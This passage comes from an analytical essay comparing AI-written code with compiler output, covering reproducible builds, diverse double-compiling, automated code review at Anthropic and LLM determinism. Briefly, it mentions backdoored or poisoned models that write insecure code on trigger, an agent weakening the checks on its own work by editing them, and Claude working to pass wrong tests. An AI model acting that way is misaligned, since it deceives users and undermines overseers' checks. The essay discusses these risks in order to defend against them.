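Most other collections of software are far behind. The July report from Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that promotes the practice, summarises a study of 12,180 popular releases on PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. Two automatic rebuilding tools produced exact matches in only 15.4 and 19.1 percent of their rebuilds. The researchers accepted many more after using fixed rules to discount harmless differences, but somebody has to decide which differences are harmless. Cannon (2026) points out in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI* that Python has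 no defined way to do such rebuilds.

Builds also become harder to repeat as they age. In another study in the same report, researchers tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of open-source Android apps that had once been reproduced. They could still build 83 percent of them, and 94 percent of those matched. Most failures were due to missing packages the apps needed.

Rebuilding would have exposed event-stream's hidden code, because minifying the readable file would have given a different result. It would also have exposed XcodeGhost if the person rebuilding the app had a clean copy of Xcode. But it would not have caught the XZ backdoor. Distributors built XZ from the release archive, so anyone who repeated the build from the same archive would have reproduced the backdoor exactly.

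To catch a case like XZ, people also have to compare the archive with the repository. This is hard because projects don't always label which version in the repository they used for a release. A third study in the report found that going by the labels worked about 85 percent of the time for 2,984 Python packages. For the rest, auditors would have had more than 10 million recorded changes to check. The researchers cut that to under 65,000 by comparing file contents instead. Debian now has a service, Debaudit, that checks source packages for similar discrepancies.

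### Diverse double-compiling

Rebuilding the compiler from its clean source doesn't expose Thompson's change either, because the altered compiler produces another altered compiler. In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler (2009) developed a test that does expose it, based on a short 1998 post by Henry Spencer. The test needs a second, unrelated compiler.

Call the suspect compiler A, its source s and the second compiler T. Write c(s, X) for the file that results from compiling s with compiler X. In the simplest case, where A is supposed to have compiled itself, the test goes like this:

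1. Compile s with A. The result should be A again, which confirms that the testers have the right source and settings. Thompson's compiler would pass this step.
2. Compile s with T, and call the result B.
3. Compile s again, this time with B.
4. Compare the result with A, bit by bit.

The suspect compiler passes if

$$c(s,\,c(s,T)) = A$$

The comparison leaves out B itself, which will normally look nothing like A, because different compilers produce different machine code from the same source. Wheeler gives the example of a program that prints 2 + 2. Two C compilers will turn it into different files, but both files print 4 when run. Similarly, A and B are different files that should do the same job, because both are supposed to be translations of s. That job is compiling, so A and B should produce identical files when each compiles s.

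If A contains Thompson's change, B doesn't, because A wasn't used to make B. B therefore compiles s into a clean compiler, which differs from A.

The compiler whose source code is s must be deterministic, or an untampered A could fail the test. T must compile s correctly and must not contain a matching hidden change. Beyond that, T can be slow and unsuitable for everyday work. The tester can choose T long after the attack, or write a small compiler for the purpose, so the attacker would have to guess which compilers to tamper with. Wheeler proved that the method works under these assumptions and demonstrated it on four compilers, including GCC and a small one with a deliberate Thompson-style change.

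*David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* describes a later use of the technique on GNU Mes, a small C compiler from which people can build a whole operating system. Developers compiled it on three Linux distributions with three versions of GCC and got identical results. Wheeler welcomed this but said it raised confidence only somewhat, because those systems share a lot of code.

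The makers of the programming language Go avoid the problem in another way, by never requiring a version of the Go compiler to compile itself. Anyone can build each version from an earlier release, in a chain that goes back to a version written in C. research!rsc explains that a change therefore cannot survive only in compiled form.

A compiler that passes Wheeler's test may still do things its users wouldn't want. Wheeler mentions a 2016 discovery that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was quietly adding calls to the programs it compiled to collect usage data. His test can't normally detect a feature that the compiler's own makers put in its source. It does let people rely on what they read in the source, which is much easier to read than machine code.

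### Signed build provenance

Build provenance is a record of how a file was built. It typically gives the repository and exact version of the source, the build instructions, the service that ran them and a fingerprint of the finished file. The build service signs the record with a secret key. A user can check that the signature is genuine, that the fingerprint matches the file, and that the recorded source is the expected one.

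This takes less work than a rebuild and doesn't require a reproducible build. If npm had required such records in 2018, the event-stream attacker would have had to put the harmful code, or a script that added it, in the public repository instead of uploading a minified file from a private computer. XcodeGhost's victims could have used a related check, since Apple signs its copies of Xcode.

However, the user has to trust the build service. The attackers who broke into the software company SolarWinds altered its code during the build, and the company then signed the result as usual. An independent rebuild could have exposed the change, but a signature couldn't. Even so, Cannon notes that if a build tool turns out to be compromised, a record of the tools used makes it easier to find the affected files.

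### Applying these defences to AI-written code

Once a team has accepted AI-written code, it can protect the later steps as it would for any other program. If an agent had written `addTax`, the TypeScript compiler and Terser would still turn it into the same minified line every time, and an outsider could confirm this. Debian's developers voted in 2026 to allow language models in Debian's development, and the rule on reproducible packages applies no matter who wrote the source.

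joey (2026), in *Debian and the sirens*, raises a different worry about that vote. The author, a former Debian developer, spent years shortening Debian's long and repetitive build scripts, and fears that nobody will bother to simplify such things if a model can write them. This matters for tampering too, because the script that activated the XZ backdoor was hidden among files of that kind.

The step from prompt to code is harder to protect. People can compare builds because the same source, tools and instructions should produce the same file, but a prompt such as "add sales tax to the prices" has no single expected result. Even if a team made a model's output repeatable, a second run would confirm only that this model wrote the code from this prompt. If somebody had tampered with the model, it would write the same harmful code both times, just as Thompson's compiler passes the first step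 of Wheeler's test.

It may seem natural to use a second, unrelated model in the way that Wheeler uses a second compiler. But his test works because s determines what A and B should do, down to the last bit of their output. A prompt leaves most of the program open. Asked for the tax function, two models might write these lines:

```js
return price + price * rate;                             // one model
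return Math.round((price + price * rate) * 100) / 100;   // another model
```

Only the second line rounds to whole cents. The difference could alert the shop to its missing rule, but it isn't evidence of tampering. Two honest models would produce many such differences in a larger program.

The team could compare only the two programs' results and ignore their text, an old idea called N-version programming. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had several people write programs separately from one specification, then ran them on a million test inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs more often than they would have by chance. Wheeler explains why his test doesn't have this weakness. He suggests that programs can share failures when part of a specification is unusually complex. Two language models may well share mistakes for that reason, and also because they learned from much of the same public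 code.

Comparing results is even less likely to catch deliberate tampering. Suppose one model writes a login function that accepts a second password, like the one Thompson's compiler produced. The two models' functions would agree on every password the team tried, unless the team happened to try that one. Wheeler's testers don't have to search for the right input, because the only one that matters is the compiler's source, which they have. For AI-written code, a proof would be a better substitute for Wheeler's test than a second model. Djinnlang's specifications must define the output for every valid input, so a login function with a secret password would fail its proof, but few teams have a specification that complete.

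A record of which model wrote which code, such as the ones Cursor proposes, would help a team find the code to re-examine if it learned that someone had tampered with a model. This is a realistic concern, because researchers have shown that an attacker who manipulates a model or its training data can make it write insecure code in circumstances the attacker chooses. Unlike Thompson's compiler, such a model puts its additions in the source code, where a reviewer or a scanning tool might find them. Thompson had to keep his change out of the source because people might read it, but an attacker wouldn't need to hide a second password from a team that never reads its AI-written code.

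## Software teams that stop reading AI-written code

Some professional programmers already leave most of their AI-written code unread. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes an OpenAI researcher who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". At Anthropic, Claude writes about 90 percent of the code of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and the team has handed most of the reading to machines. These programmers argue that other checks can replace reading, and they generally don't claim that the model is as reliable as a compiler.

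### Schluntz's conditions

Erik Schluntz, who researches coding agents at Anthropic, argued for vibe coding in production ("prod"), the version of a program that customers use, in the talk *Vibe coding in prod* (2025). Schluntz uses "vibe coding" strictly, to mean that programmers forget the code exists. Someone who has AI write a lot of code but checks each piece as it arrives isn't vibe coding by this definition.

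His main reason was the pace of progress. AI could then do tasks that took a person about an hour, and the length of task it could handle was doubling every seven months. A programmer can review an hour's worth of code, but nobody could keep up with an agent that produced a week's worth at a time.

Schluntz compared this to the early days of compilers, when he supposed many programmers still read the assembly to see whether it looked like what they would have written. As systems grew, they had to trust the compiler. That is roughly what happened with FORTRAN, but although the size of programs explains why people had to stop reading the assembly, it doesn't explain why it was safe to stop.

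Schluntz justifies not reading the code by comparing programmers to managers. A chief executive who isn't an accountant can check a few figures in the accounts, and a product manager who can't program can try out the product. He says programmers should likewise forget the code, keep the product in mind, and look for a level at which they can check the work without knowing how it was done.

He made an exception for technical debt, the shortcuts and messy code that make a program harder to change later. He knew of no good way to measure it except by reading the code. He therefore recommended vibe coding mainly for "leaf nodes", the parts of a program that nothing else depends on. In the web shop, a page that charts last month's sales would be a leaf node, but `addTax` would not, because the checkout, invoices and refunds all use it.

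Schluntz's example was a 22,000-line change, mostly written by Claude, to the code Anthropic uses for reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good results. People spent days working out the requirements and guiding Claude. Most of the change was in leaf nodes, and people reviewed the parts that others would need to build on. The team ran long stress tests for stability and designed the system so that a person could easily check its inputs and outputs. Schluntz said these steps made the team as confident in the change as in any other, and that the approach saved about a week of work.

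Schluntz gave no figures on faults found later, and people did read the parts they considered most important. The example therefore supports a narrower practice than the talk's title suggests. When an audience member asked about security, he replied that this system ran entirely offline, so the team was very confident it couldn't cause security problems.

Few programs are so isolated, and the leaf-node rule doesn't make up for that. `getRate`, the browser add-on function that sent the user's full page address to a server, could count as a leaf if nothing else in the add-on depends on it. Any technical debt in it would be contained, but the user's data would still leave the computer. Schluntz answered that the person in charge must know enough to recognise what is dangerous, and he advised people with no technical background against building a business this way.

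### What code review finds

Addy Osmani, who works on the AI coding tool Claude Code, used to advise programmers to review every line of generated code. In *The Code Nobody Reads* (September 2026), he withdrew that advice. He argues that every change still needs some review and a person who owns the decision to release it, but that reading every line carefully is no longer the only way to review it. He expects every industry to stop reading most of its code once it has another good reason to trust that code. He acknowledges that his job means he isn't neutral.

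Osmani thinks the speed of this shift depends on how hard it is to check work that nobody read and how hard it is to undo a failure that the checks miss. Both can vary a lot within one program. If an agent gives the web shop's buttons the wrong colour, anyone can spot the mistake and fix it in minutes. If `addTax` is wrong for a month, the shop can correct the function quickly but must then refund thousands of customers. Nobody can recall the page addresses that `getRate` sent out.

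Teams that stop reading code can lose more than a way to find defects. Osmani cites a 2013 study in which Microsoft researchers asked developers why they reviewed code. Finding defects was the most common answer, but only 14 percent of the 570 review comments the researchers classified were about defects. The rest passed on knowledge, suggested better approaches or upheld the team's habits. The count doesn't measure the value of each comment, and one about a serious defect may matter more than fifty about style. Still, a machine that only finds bugs would replace a fairly small part of what reviewers did.

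Machines have become quite good at finding bugs in code changes. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a system in which several agents look for bugs in each proposed change, try to rule out false alarms and rank what remains. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average. Before Anthropic introduced the system, 16 percent of changes received substantive comments, and afterwards 54 percent did. Engineers marked fewer than 1 percent of the findings as incorrect. In one case, the system flagged a single changed line that looked routine but would have stopped users from logging in to a service. The engineer said they wouldn't have caught it.

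These figures show that the reviewer finds real problems, but they don't measure how many it misses. Osmani reports a better test, in which Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. Automated review of every change would have caught about a third of them before release. That is useful because the checks in place at the time had missed all of these bugs, but the automated reviewer would still have missed most of them. The test also leaves out bugs that people caught and the automated reviewer would have missed, which matter most to a team that wants to stop having people review code.

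The amount of code gives teams a strong reason to try not reading it. Osmani writes that in the second quarter of 2026 the typical Anthropic engineer merged (added to the shared version of the program) about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. He says nobody reads eight times as much code carefully.

### How the Claude Code team checks its changes

Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, describe what a typical change goes through:

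1. Claude runs the tests and builds the program. A second agent, which hasn't seen the first one's work, reviews the change.
2. Automatic checks run on several kinds of computer, and a failure blocks the change.
3. Agents look for bugs and other agents vote on each finding. A separate review looks for security problems.
4. A program estimates the risk and decides whether no person, one person or two people must approve the change.
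5. The checks run again on the newest version of the program with the change included.
6. Employees use the new version first, and customers get it gradually. If something goes wrong, the team can switch the feature off or undo the change.

The Claude Code team wants most changes to involve at most one person, who may be the author, with no rise in failures. A change that only its author has seen hasn't had code review in the usual sense. Earlier, when Anthropic offered its automated reviewer to customers, it said that approval was "still a human call". The Claude Code team no longer requires a person to approve changes in the lowest risk group.

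Some parts of the program always need a person's approval. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a programmer's response to the article, lists billing, the program that installs updates, and the files that control the automatic checks. An agent that could edit those last files unsupervised could weaken the checks on its own work. According to *RADAR at Meta* (Vaughan, 2026), Meta also sorts changes by risk, approving low-risk ones automatically and sending the others to human reviewers.

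From June to September 2026, the number of changes merged into Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that the team later reverted, or undid, fell by more than 40 percent. This is encouraging, though the team itself reported the figures. If the number of changes had exactly doubled and the reverted share had fallen by exactly 40 percent, the number of reverted changes would still have risen by 20 percent (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). Reverts also include only the faults that somebody noticed and chose to fix by undoing the change.

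Much depends on the tests, and Osmani's *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (2026) recommends three kinds. For the web shop, an end-to-end test might put an item in the basket, pay for it and check the receipt. A property test would try thousands of random prices and check a rule that should always hold, for example that every total is in whole cents. A differential test would run the old and new versions on the same orders and report any differences, much as Csmith's makers compared compilers. None of these tests requires anyone to read the new code, though somebody still has to supply the rules.

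The automated reviewers also caused problems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions a change that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and a reviewer that spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. According to paddo, the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink. The team also turns each past incident into a test for the reviewer, and accepts changes to the reviewer only if they raise its score.

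paddo's main objection is that every reviewer in the process is Claude, so that five votes may share one blind spot. He has a second company's model review changes after Claude. In his logs he found 51 cases where the second model looked at a change Claude had already reviewed. In 45 of them it found at least one real bug, and in 29 a serious one. One bug counted a refund twice if the payment service was slow to respond, and another let one user read another's files.

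The numbers are rough, as paddo admits. A single large change accounts for 12 of the 29 serious cases, Claude decided which findings were real, and some of the bugs may have entered the code between the two reviews. He also doesn't report how often a second review by Claude would have found something, so part of the benefit may have come simply from reviewing the code twice. His other tests do suggest that the choice of model matters. On one task, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while a Gemini model passed them every time.

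### The C compiler written by Claude agents

A compiler is among the best candidates for code that people leave unread, because many ways to check one already exist. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes an experiment from early 2026 in which 16 agents worked on a compiler for two weeks, with no person directing them from task to task. They wrote 100,000 lines of Rust at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler could compile a version of Linux for three kinds of processor, and it passed 99 percent of the tests in most of the test suites Carlini tried, including one of GCC's.

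Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment. He found that the tests had to be nearly perfect, because Claude would work to pass them even if they defined the wrong problem. He could start from collections of tests that compiler developers had built over decades. He also had the agents compile well-known open-source programs to see whether the compiled programs worked.

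This worked well until the agents reached Linux. A collection of tests contains hundreds of separate problems, so each agent could take a different one. Linux was one enormous problem, and all 16 agents kept finding the same bug, fixing it and overwriting one another's work. Carlini's solution was to use GCC as a reference:

1. Compile most of Linux's files with GCC, and a random selection with the new compiler.
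2. Start the resulting system. If it works, the fault isn't in that selection.
3. If it fails, compile some of the selected files with GCC instead and try again, until only the files that cause the fault are left.

Each agent could then work on a different bug. Some bugs appeared only when the new compiler had compiled two particular files together, and finding those took an extra round of searching.

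The agents' compiler still had several limitations. Its code for the first stage of starting Linux on an ordinary PC took up over 60 kilobytes, and Linux allows only 32, so the compiler hands that stage to GCC. The agents' own assembler and linker were still faulty. Even with every optimisation turned on, the compiled programs ran less efficiently than GCC's with none. Towards the end, new features and fixes often broke working features.

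*The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, reviewed the compiler's code and was generally impressed. The experiment used Claude Opus 4.6, and later models would probably get further. Later that year, an agent wrote Rinard's compiler for Axon, which came with proofs.

Passing these tests would not make the compiler trustworthy, because it lacks GCC's long record of use. Carlini, who used to break into companies' products to test their security, wrote that he was uneasy about programmers releasing software they had never personally verified.

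Most software is harder to check than a compiler. The C standard specifies what a C compiler should do, and developers can compare a new compiler's results with GCC's for almost any program. The web shop has no such standard and no other implementation known to be correct. The agents would have a reference only if they were rewriting an existing system, and matching the old system's results would preserve its mistakes, such as totals that aren't in whole cents.

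### A fix that stopped the crash and broke the program

Trail of Bits describes a 2025 case in which an obvious check gave the wrong result. The company makes Vendetect, a tool that looks for code copied between projects. A developer ran it on two projects, and it crashed. He asked for help from Claude, which attributed the crash to a function that calls itself repeatedly, something that can exhaust a program's memory in Python. Claude wrote a detailed explanation and submitted a rewritten function.

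The engineer who wrote the original function reviewed the change and found the explanation plausible. The new version stopped the crash, but Vendetect now reported nothing and its tests failed.

The real cause was two files in the developer's project whose names differed only in capitalization. Macs normally treat such names as the same, so Git, the program that stores the project's history, reported an error. Vendetect had passed on the error with technical details that made it look like a crash. The function was unrelated to the problem and never called itself more than a few times.

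Trail of Bits concludes that people should review a model's code as thoroughly as they would a newcomer's, and never accept it without testing. The case supports the advice about testing better than the advice about reading. The engineer knew the function well but still half believed the explanation. Running the program and its tests exposed the mistake, and a machine could have done that. The Claude Code team's first step would have blocked this change before anyone saw it.

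Finding the real cause still required someone who knew why the function was safe. A team that lacked Vendetect's tests and checked only whether the crash had gone away would have accepted the change. One mistake by a 2025 model doesn't show how often such mistakes happen, and current models may well run the tests without being asked.

Some faults escape both readers and ordinary tests. Cortex's *A practical guide to risk-based code review* describes a team whose software ran at half the speed after they upgraded a library of ready-made code. The team discovered this only by testing the system under heavy load for a week. No agent caught the slowdown because none was running tests that long.

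### What happens to human review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on the wider effects. It followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technical head asked engineers to use AI to double the number of merged changes per engineer within a year. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI. To allow for other causes, they also looked at colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months.

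Developers went from about 21 changes a month to 44. The researchers attribute at least a 1.5-fold increase to AI. They can't tell how much of the rest was due to AI too, because it reached everyone at once. The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many changes, but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. Review changed accordingly:

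| Share of changes that received | Before | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A person's review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Human reviewers approved about half of all changes without commenting, before and after. A silent approval may follow a careful reading or none at all, so the share of changes that people read could be well below 68 percent.

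The share of code changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures don't capture undiscovered defects, service failures or code that is becoming harder to maintain. They also didn't measure security flaws. Other companies may gain less from AI, because this one didn't limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects, where AI helped most.

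Bodkin and colleagues found a similar pattern in public AI projects from 224 organisations. By June 2026, regular contributors were typically submitting 183 percent more code than in early 2024. People other than the author still reviewed about 80 percent of changes with no sign of AI use and a somewhat smaller share of AI-assisted changes. They reviewed under 30 percent of changes from accounts that submitted hundreds automatically.

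Per thousand lines, AI-assisted changes received 36 percent as many review comments as changes did in early 2024, and other changes received 46 percent as many. If reviewers had written the same number of comments while the code grew by 183 percent, the rate would have fallen to about 35 percent of its early 2024 level. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different groups of changes, but it agrees with the finding by He and Agarwal's team that the typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout. People seem to have a fairly fixed capacity for careful review, and AI-written code has exceeded it even in teams that never decided to stop reading.

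Comment counts can also fall for good reasons, such as when an automated reviewer has already found the routine mistakes. Bodkin and colleagues therefore treat the decline as a sign of reduced attention that needs investigating, not as proof of it.

### Why some programmers keep reading

Programmers who still read AI-written code often do so for reasons other than finding bugs. ezyang (2025) reviews other people's changes and often finds the kind of needless checks that annoyed GNOME's reviewers. ezyang could get these removed by passing the comments straight to Claude Code, but the larger problem is that the person who submitted the change either didn't read it or didn't see anything wrong with it. The review is meant to persuade that person to share ezyang's view of good code, so that the next change is better.

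Armin Ronacher, whom Willison (2026) quotes, says that a programmer who wanted to change a colleague's part of a system used to have to read the code and ask questions. Much of that was a waste of time, but it was also how the two found out whether they still agreed about how the system worked. If an agent makes the change in an hour, they may never have that conversation. The Claude Code team accepts part of this loss and says, according to InfoQ, that nobody has a complete mental model of the program.

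Willison takes a position between the two camps. He thinks that reading every line was never the most effective way to check a change, and that a programmer's main skill is now giving clear instructions and confirming that the agent followed them. But he objects to people sending colleagues AI-written code they haven't reviewed, because that leaves the checking to someone else.

Other teams read selectively. Cortex suggests nobody needs to read every line of a mechanical change, such as renaming a function, if the tests still pass. It recommends close reading for code that affects security or customers' data, runs very often or has to last for years. This is close to Schluntz's rule, but it would also cover `getRate`, which his would not.

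Bodkin and colleagues would require companies that develop the most advanced AI to understand their own work. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work and ask the people responsible for it to explain its design and behaviour without help from AI. If they couldn't, the company would have to hold back anything that depended on that work until they could. The auditors would test what people understood, not how they learned it, so a team could pass without having read every line. Holding the audit as a meeting would make it harder for people to pass off a model's answers as their own, as some GNOME extension developers did. The meeting would also take up the time of engineers who are already too busy to read the code.

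## Where AI-written software differs from compiler output

The table compares the older kinds of unread code with a typical case of AI-written code, where someone describes a program in English and a coding agent writes it.

| Unread code | Input fixes behaviour | Output repeatable | Independent check | Source kept | Errors found through shared use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine code from GCC | Yes, apart from what C leaves open | Yes, with the same version and settings | Tests of the finished program | Yes | Yes, by a huge number of users |
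| Machine code from CompCert | Yes, apart from what C leaves open | Yes | A proof for most of the compiler, plus tests | Yes | Partly, since fewer people use it |
| Minified JavaScript | Yes, if the program avoids a few unusual features | Usually | Tests, and a rebuild in Mozilla's store | Yes | Yes |
| C from a qualified generator | Yes, within a safe subset of diagrams | Yes, for one fixed version | Tests of the generator under DO-330 | Yes, as a diagram | Partly |
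| Java bytecode | Yes | Usually | A verifier that checks types | Yes | Yes, for the compiler and the verifier |
| AI-written code | No, the model fills many gaps | Rarely | Whatever the team sets up | Only if the team keeps the code itself | Only if the program becomes popular |

Djinnlang would need its own row, because its specifications determine every output and a verifier checks the code. The first column probably matters more than repeatability, which critics of the compiler analogy usually raise first.

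### Ordinary language leaves choices open

Suppose the web shop's owner tells an agent, "Free delivery on orders over 50 dollars." A customer then orders goods for 45 dollars, and tax brings the total to 54. The owner's sentence doesn't settle whether this customer pays for delivery. The code has to:

```ts
const deliveryFee = priceBeforeTax > 50 ? 0 : 6;
```

A line of code might charge customers 6 dollars unless the price before tax is more than 50, so a customer whose price passes 50 only after tax would still pay the charge. A programmer writing that line has to decide which price to compare, and the compiler carries out that decision exactly. If an AI agent writes the line, the software's owner may never learn that there was a decision to make.

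In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, a note from the late 1970s, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued that formal notation is valuable because its few simple rules exclude a lot of nonsense that people can hardly avoid in their own language. He thought ordinary language feels natural because it makes it easy to write "statements the nonsense of which is not obvious". He also doubted that machines that understood English or Dutch would save people any work, since a new way of communicating can create extra work on both sides. He suspected that such machines would be as hard to build as to use. People have since built them, but whether they are hard to use is still in dispute.

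Programmers had heard similar promises before. In the 1940s "automatic programming" meant what is now called an assembler, which let people type a short name for an instruction instead of punching its holes in paper tape. Backus used the phrase for FORTRAN in 1958. Each time, programmers got a more convenient formal language but still had to make the decisions. By the 1980s some people hoped for systems that would need only a description of the result. Such systems tended to produce very slow programs, and people made mistakes in the descriptions just as they did in code. Language models have done much more to reduce the slowness than the mistakes in descriptions.

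Even a formal input can leave something open. Trail of Bits asked three leading models of late 2025 to translate this C function into Python:

```c
int increment(int n) {
    return n + 1;
}
```

All three returned `n + 1` in Python too. The two versions can differ when `n` is 2,147,483,647, usually the largest number a C `int` can hold. Python's integers have no fixed maximum, so the Python version returns 2,147,483,648. In C, exceeding the limit is undefined behaviour.

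The translation is faithful by the definition in CompCert's theorem, because C allows any result when the sum is too large. Trail of Bits nevertheless presents the difference as a change of meaning that none of the models detected. The example better supports another of its points, that nobody could translate the function exactly without knowing what its author expected. The author may have known that `n` would always be small, or may have inspected the assembly, seen what one compiler did when the sum was too large and relied on that behavior elsewhere.

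Compilers also get inputs with gaps, but the C standard lists its gaps, and programmers have tools that look for them. Nobody could write such a list for the sentence about free delivery.

Language models have also made plain translation errors. In *Exploring the Feasibility of End-to-End Large Language Model as a Compiler*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) had models translate 20 small C programs directly into assembly. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, succeeded 28 percent of the time on a server with an Intel processor and 35 percent on an Apple laptop. Models have improved greatly since then, so these figures are mostly of historical interest.

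Haldar, who made the compiler comparison early, has a good reply to Dijkstra in *Dijkstra would've (incorrectly) HATED vibe-coding*. He accepts Dijkstra's argument for operating systems and compilers, but not for most applications, whose specifications were already in ordinary language. A product manager writes a loose description, programmers turn it into software, and they all adjust it until they like the result. Haldar says that if applications had a clear standard of correctness, managers could hand over a document and programmers would need nothing more from them.

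This describes the web shop well. Its owner might have no opinion about the 45-dollar order until a customer complains. But the process works partly because a programmer who has to write `priceBeforeTax` notices the question and can ask it. An agent can also ask, or list the decisions it made. The list would be much shorter than the code, and the owner could read it in a minute, but the agent might leave out a decision that mattered.

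tomassetti.me's *AI Coding Feels Like Using an Unreliable Compiler* points out that prompts also omit things a developer knows without thinking about them, such as whether a fix is for a demonstration this afternoon or has to last twenty years. The article recommends domain-specific languages, which are small formal languages for a single subject. The shop's might contain the line `free delivery when price_before_tax > 50`. A person and a model would draft the rules together, the person would review them, and a conventional generator would produce most of the code. This would restore something like the compiler's guarantee, at the cost of designing the language first.

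### The dispute over determinism

*I still care about the code* calls language models "inferrers" and contrasts them with compilers, which turn structured input into repeatable output. Trail of Bits considers this the fundamental difference. Asked to "add error handling" to a function, a model might check the inputs one time and write errors to a log the next. *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?* (Loukides, 2024) cites the programmer Kevlin Henney, who says that software needs a "repository of determinism", a layer that definitively specifies what the program does. Assembly once played this role and source code does now, but Loukides argues that a prompt can't.

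Much of the variation comes from deliberate randomness. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a score for every possible next token, and the software running it usually picks one of the likelier tokens at random. The same prompt often produces different text even at a setting called temperature zero, which should prevent this by making the software always pick the token with the highest score.

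Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traced this mainly to rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of a sum can change its result:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

A server handles many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which its chips add numbers. The token scores for a user's request can therefore change slightly depending on how busy the server is. If two tokens are nearly tied, that can change which one is chosen, and the tokens after it may change too.

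Thinking Machines Lab gave one model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 gave it as New York City. After the lab made the order of the model's additions independent of the batch size, all 1,000 answers matched. In a separate test, the fix increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42.

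Other developers soon adopted the idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a repeatable mode for SGLang, a program for running models on servers. But *LLM-42* (2026) found that people mostly used such modes for debugging and verification, perhaps because they reduce a server's output. In *CoRun* (2026), Zhao, Yang and colleagues measured that loss at up to 74 percent and recovered much of it by controlling the shape of the batches. Their method doesn't guarantee repeatable results across different hardware or versions of the underlying software.

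Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, gave the goal a formal definition. Take two requests to the same model on the same set-up, with the same prompt and the same starting point for any random choices. Write o₁(i) and o₂(i) for the scores and the token that each produces at position i. The system is deterministic if

$$o_1(i) = o_2(i) \quad \text{for every position } i \text{ that both requests reach}$$

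with the scores equal to the last bit. Qin and colleagues tested the repeatable modes of SGLang and a similar program, vLLM. With a Llama model, most passed every comparison. With a Gemma model, every one of them failed some comparisons in each kind of test, although a tiny difference in scores often leaves the text unchanged. Their own system, Vosti, comes with a proof and matched in all 5,488 comparisons.

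Language models can therefore produce repeatable output, so it is too strong to call them nondeterministic by nature. But Qin and colleagues note that a deterministic system can still produce the wrong output. Ubuntu's copy of GCC got the comparison of 1 with 255 wrong every time, and a deterministic model could just as consistently write code that fails to round prices.

The guarantee is also limited to one exact prompt and one version of a model. Loukides observes that programmers keep changing their prompts to get better code, and that companies keep replacing their models. Correcting one line of a C program normally leaves the rest behaving as before, but if the shop's owner corrects one word of a prompt and regenerates the program, even a perfectly deterministic model might write a very different one.

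*Metadata-Driven AI* (2026) answers the critics more simply: a model can write the code once, and the code then runs without the model. The paper cites Compiled AI, a system for business software that runs security checks and tests on each generated program before anyone uses it. An agent might write `addTax` differently each time, but the version the shop installs returns the same total for the same inputs. Human programmers also vary in how they write a function, and this isn't usually considered a flaw in their code.

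This seems right to me for any single finished program, so the dispute over determinism matters less than either side suggests. However, the paper also lists as an advantage that an analyst can read and correct the generated code, which doesn't support leaving it unread.

### Which file is the source code?

OpenSSF takes its definition of source code, the preferred form for making changes, from the *GNU General Public License version 3*, which counts every other form as object code. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition* also excludes "intermediate forms such as the output of a preprocessor or translator" from source code.

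Even if a language model is a translator from English, this clause might not exclude all AI-written code. The same definition requires the form in which a programmer would prefer to modify the program. That form depends on how a team works, so not every project would have to publish its prompts instead of its code.

If a team edits only a detailed specification and has a model rewrite the whole program from it each time, the specification is the source and the program is object code, even if it is readable JavaScript. Most teams instead have an agent edit the existing files, so those files are the source, as they were for the shop's add-on. A prompt such as "make the button blue" can't be carried out without them.

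The blog post *Prediction* expects the first arrangement to win. It suggests that source code may become a textbook-style explanation of what the program should do, with a couple of demanding tests of the whole system. The explanation and tests, together with a particular model, would define a range of possible programs. If the explanation were precise enough, the vast majority of those programs would be correct, and a team could run several of them side by side.

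Regenerating a program from its explanation is plausible when the program is new, but harder once people have started using it. Suppose a shop's first program stored 3 April as 03/04 and the explanation never mentioned dates. Either date format would have been fine before the launch, but a regenerated program might read the old orders as 4 March and refuse returns that the shop should accept. Its tests could all pass if they created their own orders.

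The team could add the date format and other such details to the explanation until it determined nearly everything that mattered, but by then it would resemble a program. Djinnlang's generated code can be treated as disposable because its specifications are already that detailed. Quesma's *Vibe coding needs git blame* recommends keeping ordinary prompts as "useful context, not a reliable build input".

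A team that doesn't read its AI-written code usually has no other text that determines what the program does, whereas a programmer who ignores assembly can still read the source code.

### New programs and the tests that models write for them

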